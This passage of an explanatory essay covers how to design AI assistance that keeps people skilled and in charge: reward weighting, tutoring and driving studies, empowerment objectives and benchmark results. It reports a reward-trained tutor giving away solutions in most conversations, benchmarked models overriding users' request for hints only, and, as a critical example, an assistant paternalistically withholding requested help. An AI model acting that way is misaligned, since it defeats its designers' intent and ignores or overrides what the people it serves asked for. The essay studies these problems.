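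Shao and colleagues also surveyed only people who already knew each task. An experienced accountant may be glad to stop matching invoices to payments, but a trainee who has never done it cannot say what they would miss.

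## Ways to design AI help that leave people able and in charge

An assistant learns to do what its developers reward during training, so changing the reward is the most direct way to change the help people get. Developers can also change only the interface, for example by asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Both approaches give up some speed and convenience, and someone has to decide how much.

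### Adding the person to the reward

Call the quality of the finished task T. The developers of a task-maximizing AI use the simplest possible reward:

reward = T

Now call what the person can later do without help A. A developer who cares about both could use:

reward = T + w × A

The weight w sets how much finished work the developer would give up for one more point of later ability. In an invented example, a trainee writes a report every month and takes a test alone at the end of the year. A manager scores both the reports and the test from 0 to 100.

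| Assistant | Reports (T) | Test taken alone (A) | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole report | 95 | 40 | 95 | 135 | 415 |
| Comments on the trainee's drafts | 85 | 60 | 85 | 145 | 565 |
| Gives no help | 50 | 65 | 50 | 115 | 570 |

If only report quality counts, training favours the assistant that writes the reports. Once w, the weight on the trainee's later ability, exceeds 0.5, training favours the assistant that comments on drafts, because it gives up 10 points of report quality for 20 points of later ability. Above 7, training favours an assistant that doesn't help at all, which would please neither the trainee nor the manager. The right weight also depends on the task. If the trainee will never have to write these reports alone, and doesn't want to, w should be 0.

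A is much harder to measure than T, and performance with the AI predicts it poorly. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a model used people's speed while help was available to predict their later unaided speed. It overestimated the AI users' unaided speed by an average of 0.22 correct answers a minute. Developers therefore train on substitutes for A, and their results depend on how good the substitutes are.

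### A tutor and a driving assistant

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor mathematics, with another AI playing the student. After each conversation the simulated student tried the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers. AI judges also read the conversation, and the team subtracted a penalty if any judge found that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful.

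| Penalty | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

A modest penalty removed nearly three-quarters of the giveaways and lowered success by about five points. Giveaways did not fall steadily as the penalty rose, since a penalty of 1 produced more than 0.75 did. The drop in success also overstates the loss, because the simulated student retried the same problem with the conversation still in view and could repeat an answer it had been told. Nobody checked whether a real student could solve a new problem the following week.

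People did take part in the driving experiments that Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proximal State Nudging*. In ordinary shared control, a computer blends its own steering, throttle and braking with the driver's, and here the computer's share was 80%. The new system instead considers several routes ahead and picks the one with the highest score:

score = 0.5 × learnability + 0.5 × task reward

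The learnability of a position on the track is how much better drivers do from there with help than without it. It is low where driving is so easy or so hard that help makes no difference. The system guides drivers towards positions with high learnability, and in principle helps less there, so that they can tell which results they caused themselves.

In the racing experiment, 30 students drove two laps alone, two practice laps and then two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much for those who practised with the new system as for those who practised with ordinary shared control. Students who practised without help improved their lap times more than either group, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice as the group using the new system, and learned to drive less smoothly. In a second experiment, on parallel parking, the new system produced more than seven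 times the improvement of ordinary shared control, but only from a starting angle that the students had not practised.

Each group had ten people, so these ratios are uncertain, and a sevenfold difference can be small if the comparison group barely improved. Each session lasted about an hour, so the experiments concern learning rather than the loss of a skill over years. Still, they suggest that help doesn't have to prevent learning, and that practising alone remains hard to improve on where mistakes do little harm.

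*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI coach whose only reward is the change in the learner's skill from one step to the next. The coach trains with a simulated learner whose skill changes after successes and failures, so its quality is limited by how accurately the simulation reflects the way people learn.

### Training an assistant to enlarge what people can bring about

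A developer can also reward an AI according to the range of things a person can bring about, which computer scientists call empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this measure in 2005. It is the amount, in bits, that a person's actions can affect what happens next.

Suppose someone can press one of two buttons, each of which always opens a different door. Their choice gives them 1 bit of control over which door opens. If each button opens its own door only 75% of the time and the other door otherwise, they have about 0.19 bits of control. If both buttons open the same door, they have none. With four reliable buttons that each open a different door, they have 2 bits. An assistant can therefore empower someone by adding options or by making existing ones more reliable.

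Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, turned this into a practical training method for complex settings:

1. Record what the person and the assistant do, and what happens later.
2. Train one model to predict later events from the situation and the person's action, and another to predict them without knowing the person's action.
3. Reward the assistant for the gap between the two predictions. A large gap means that the person's action made a difference.
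4. Train the assistant to increase this reward over time, and repeat.

One AI assistant helps people without guessing what they want. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, it helped its partner score 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer its partner's goals. The partner was a program imitating human players, and the team did not test the method on real people.

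Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, more empowerment guarantees that people get more of what they want on average. One assumption is that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state the world could be in. Real goals are not spread this way, which can cause problems. The researchers give the example of a family that can't travel as freely after having a child, though an assistant should not discourage them from having one. Many of the things people value, such as marrying or spending thirty years learning the violin, close off other options. Having more options also doesn't guarantee autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense.

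### Empowerment in language models

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) extended the same approach to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They observed that coding assistants often write a long block of code that goes wrong where the programmer had a decision to make, so they wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and then stop.

To train the assistant, the researchers cut finished programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the text after each cut was. They kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write exactly that much. They reasoned that typing predictable text gives a programmer little influence over what the program becomes, so the assistant may as well do it. They thought an unpredictable next step probably reflects a choice, and should be left to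 the programmer.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one that could write only short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
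| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The result is encouraging because users liked the assistant that did less. But people rejected more than nine in ten of each assistant's suggestions, and everyone worked on short contest problems.

The study also did not test what the programmers could do afterwards without help. Empowerment measures a person's influence while the assistant is there, which is closer to autonomy than to competence. An experienced programmer loses little by skipping the predictable lines, but a beginner may need to practise writing them. An assistant that always fills them in could leave the beginner in charge of a program they can't read.

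Helping one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated small grid worlds in which an assistant moved boxes to clear the way for its user while a bystander pursued their own goals. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than if the assistant had acted at random. The researchers compare this to a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that everyone else struggles to find one.

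*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a reward for an AI assistant that counts everyone affected. It measures a person's power by how many different goals they could attain, and how reliably. In its simplest form, if people can attain their goals with certainty, the formula adds up 1 divided by each person's number of attainable goals, and the assistant tries to make the total small. Two people with four goals each give ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. One person with a single goal and another with sixteen give 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06, which is worse even though they have more goals in total. This rules out empowering a manager by taking nearly everything from the staff. The proposal is theoretical so far, and the paper leaves testing to a companion study.

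### Asking people to think first

Interface changes are cheaper than retraining a model. One such change, showing users the AI's reasons so they can check them, does not reliably reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem.

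Making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's answer works more reliably, at least in one-off decisions. Researchers call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. Three versions of it failed, however, in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed most clearly with participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people most likely to accept an AI's answer without examining it.

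Much AI output is now a long draft, and people can't commit to an answer in advance for work like that. For such work, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with the draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions first, others had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and added no mental load, and combining the two exercises did not help further. In interviews with 12 other people, however, users found the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose its design by asking users would have picked the less effective one.

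Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the measures that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Hints may be an exception. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people whose assistant gave guided hints did 1.14 SD better on a problem-solving task than the baseline group, and their frustration fell as they engaged more. They also seem to have taken about 0.7 SD longer, though that difference could be due to chance. The large gain calls for some caution, because the guarded tutor in the Turkish school trial greatly raised practice scores without raising exam scores.

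Other evidence suggests that people benefit from doing their own reasoning while they use AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports on 110 people who played the board game Othello with an AI assistant and then alone. Those who had explained their thinking to the assistant played better alone, even after the researchers adjusted for prior skill. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations with Claude, finds that users who questioned and adapted the AI's output learned more than those who accepted it unchanged. People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the more engaged users may have done better because they were more interested.

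### Study modes

Several companies now offer a setting that gives users hints. ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints rather than the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks the user's understanding. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (October 2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated these modes in live classrooms.

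Such trials have now begun. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, lists one in Sierra Leone that covered 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 enrolled students. Randomly chosen classes used Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The trial tests the mode's effect when a teacher has a class use it, so it can't show whether a student alone at home would leave it on when one click would give them the complete answer.

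### What developers say and what models do

The leading developers publish documents on how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls the assistant "a tool designed to empower users and developers" and commits the company to maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also sets defaults, some of which users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the things the document defines. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and plays a crucial part in training it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

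General principles like these don't settle what to do about reliance. When a student asks for the solution to a homework problem, respecting the student's autonomy seems to require giving it, but empowering the student may require giving a hint instead. Much depends on which response is the default and how easily the student can change it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from several companies on six behaviours. For each behaviour, an AI wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another AI marked the replies, deducting points for specified faults.

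| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helps with an unusual preference without steering the user towards a conventional one | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major decision to a user who has asked the AI to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a user who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5% |
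| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that is missing | 24.2% |

The result on learning is the most worrying, because these users had explicitly asked for guidance without the answer. A typical reply explained everything step by step and then stated the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest on this test, at 62%, and GPT-5 scored 43%. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores are out of date.

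Progress between model generations was uneven, however. The newest models asked clarifying questions far more often than older ones, but scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. General improvements in a model evidently don't guarantee better support for people's agency.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximize, partly because people disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they agreed with one another less than the AI marker agreed with their average mark. Each test also covers a single reply, but reliance builds up over months.

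### The objection from paternalism

Suppose a woman asks an assistant at eleven at night to write a benefits appeal due the next morning, and it replies with a question to help her work out the argument herself. Its developers have in effect decided that her learning matters more than her sleep. This is paternalism, overriding someone's choice for their own good. In Deci and Ryan's terms, it sacrifices her autonomy to protect her competence. The assistant also knows very little about her, and she may be a tired lawyer who writes such appeals every week.

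An obvious answer is to let users choose. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for wellbeing, proposes that every provider offer at least one widely available mode trained for people's long-term good, which users would have to switch on. Some experiments have offered smaller choices. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people solving brain teasers could give their own answer before ChatGPT helped, or skip that step, because a nudge should be easy to avoid. In the puzzle game in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), some players set in advance how long they had to be stuck before help arrived.

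Giving people a choice protects them only if they choose what they will later be glad of, and the evidence that they do is mixed at best. According to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, and those who have just used it are more likely to use it for the next task. Students in the Turkish trial did not notice that they had learned less with the plain assistant. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, many users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that could have led them astray. People choosing in the middle of a task, with a deadline, feel the effort at once and notice the lost skill much later, if at all.

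But none of this shows that developers would choose better. People can also regret having learned something, such as a programming tool they never needed again. The most promising compromise is for users to decide in advance, when they aren't under pressure, what help they want, and to stay free to change their minds. A trainee could tell an assistant in January to comment on her reports but never write them, and to do her expenses without asking. In the notation above, she would set w herself for each task. She could override her instructions on a night when a report is due and her child is ill.

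Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on how people fare in the long run rather than on how satisfied they feel at the end of a conversation. Asking users three months later whether they were glad of the help would be slow and expensive, but it would let their considered judgement influence the model without anyone withholding help in the meantime.

Leaving the choice to users has limits, though. A mode that people must switch on will mostly reach those who already want to learn. At work, the employer may choose the assistant and set the deadline, so a trainee who wants to write her own reports needs her manager to allow the time. Models must also follow the user's choice, and those in the benchmark often did not.

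Sometimes other people have a stake in whether an AI user keeps their skills. A patient having a colonoscopy has an interest in whether the doctor can still spot a growth when the software fails. A clinic that makes its doctors do some examinations without AI is protecting patients, so the charge of paternalism largely doesn't apply. Schools decide what children must practise, and could reasonably also decide when children may use an assistant that gives complete answers. The objection is strongest for competent adults whose loss of skill would affect only themselves.

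### Tasks people want gone and tasks they value

Developers could avoid much of the dispute by finding out which tasks people want to be rid of, as Shao and colleagues did for American workers. But no single list will suit everyone, because the same task can be a chore to one person and a pleasure to another, or both to the same person on different days. Someone who cooks on a Tuesday because the children have to eat may be delighted if a machine does it, but resent any help with a stew they spend all Saturday making.

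There is a good case for AI that leaves beginners some of the work by default, as long as they can turn this off, because they can't know what they would miss by handing over a task they have never done. Experienced people know what they would be giving up, so the AI could by default do whatever they ask.

This distinction would matter more in a society with little necessary work. Most people now use AI for things that have to be done, and a faster result is usually better. If machines did those things, people would do many of the remaining tasks for their own sake. Someone who knits a jumper she could easily buy wants to do the knitting, so an assistant would be wrong to finish it for her.
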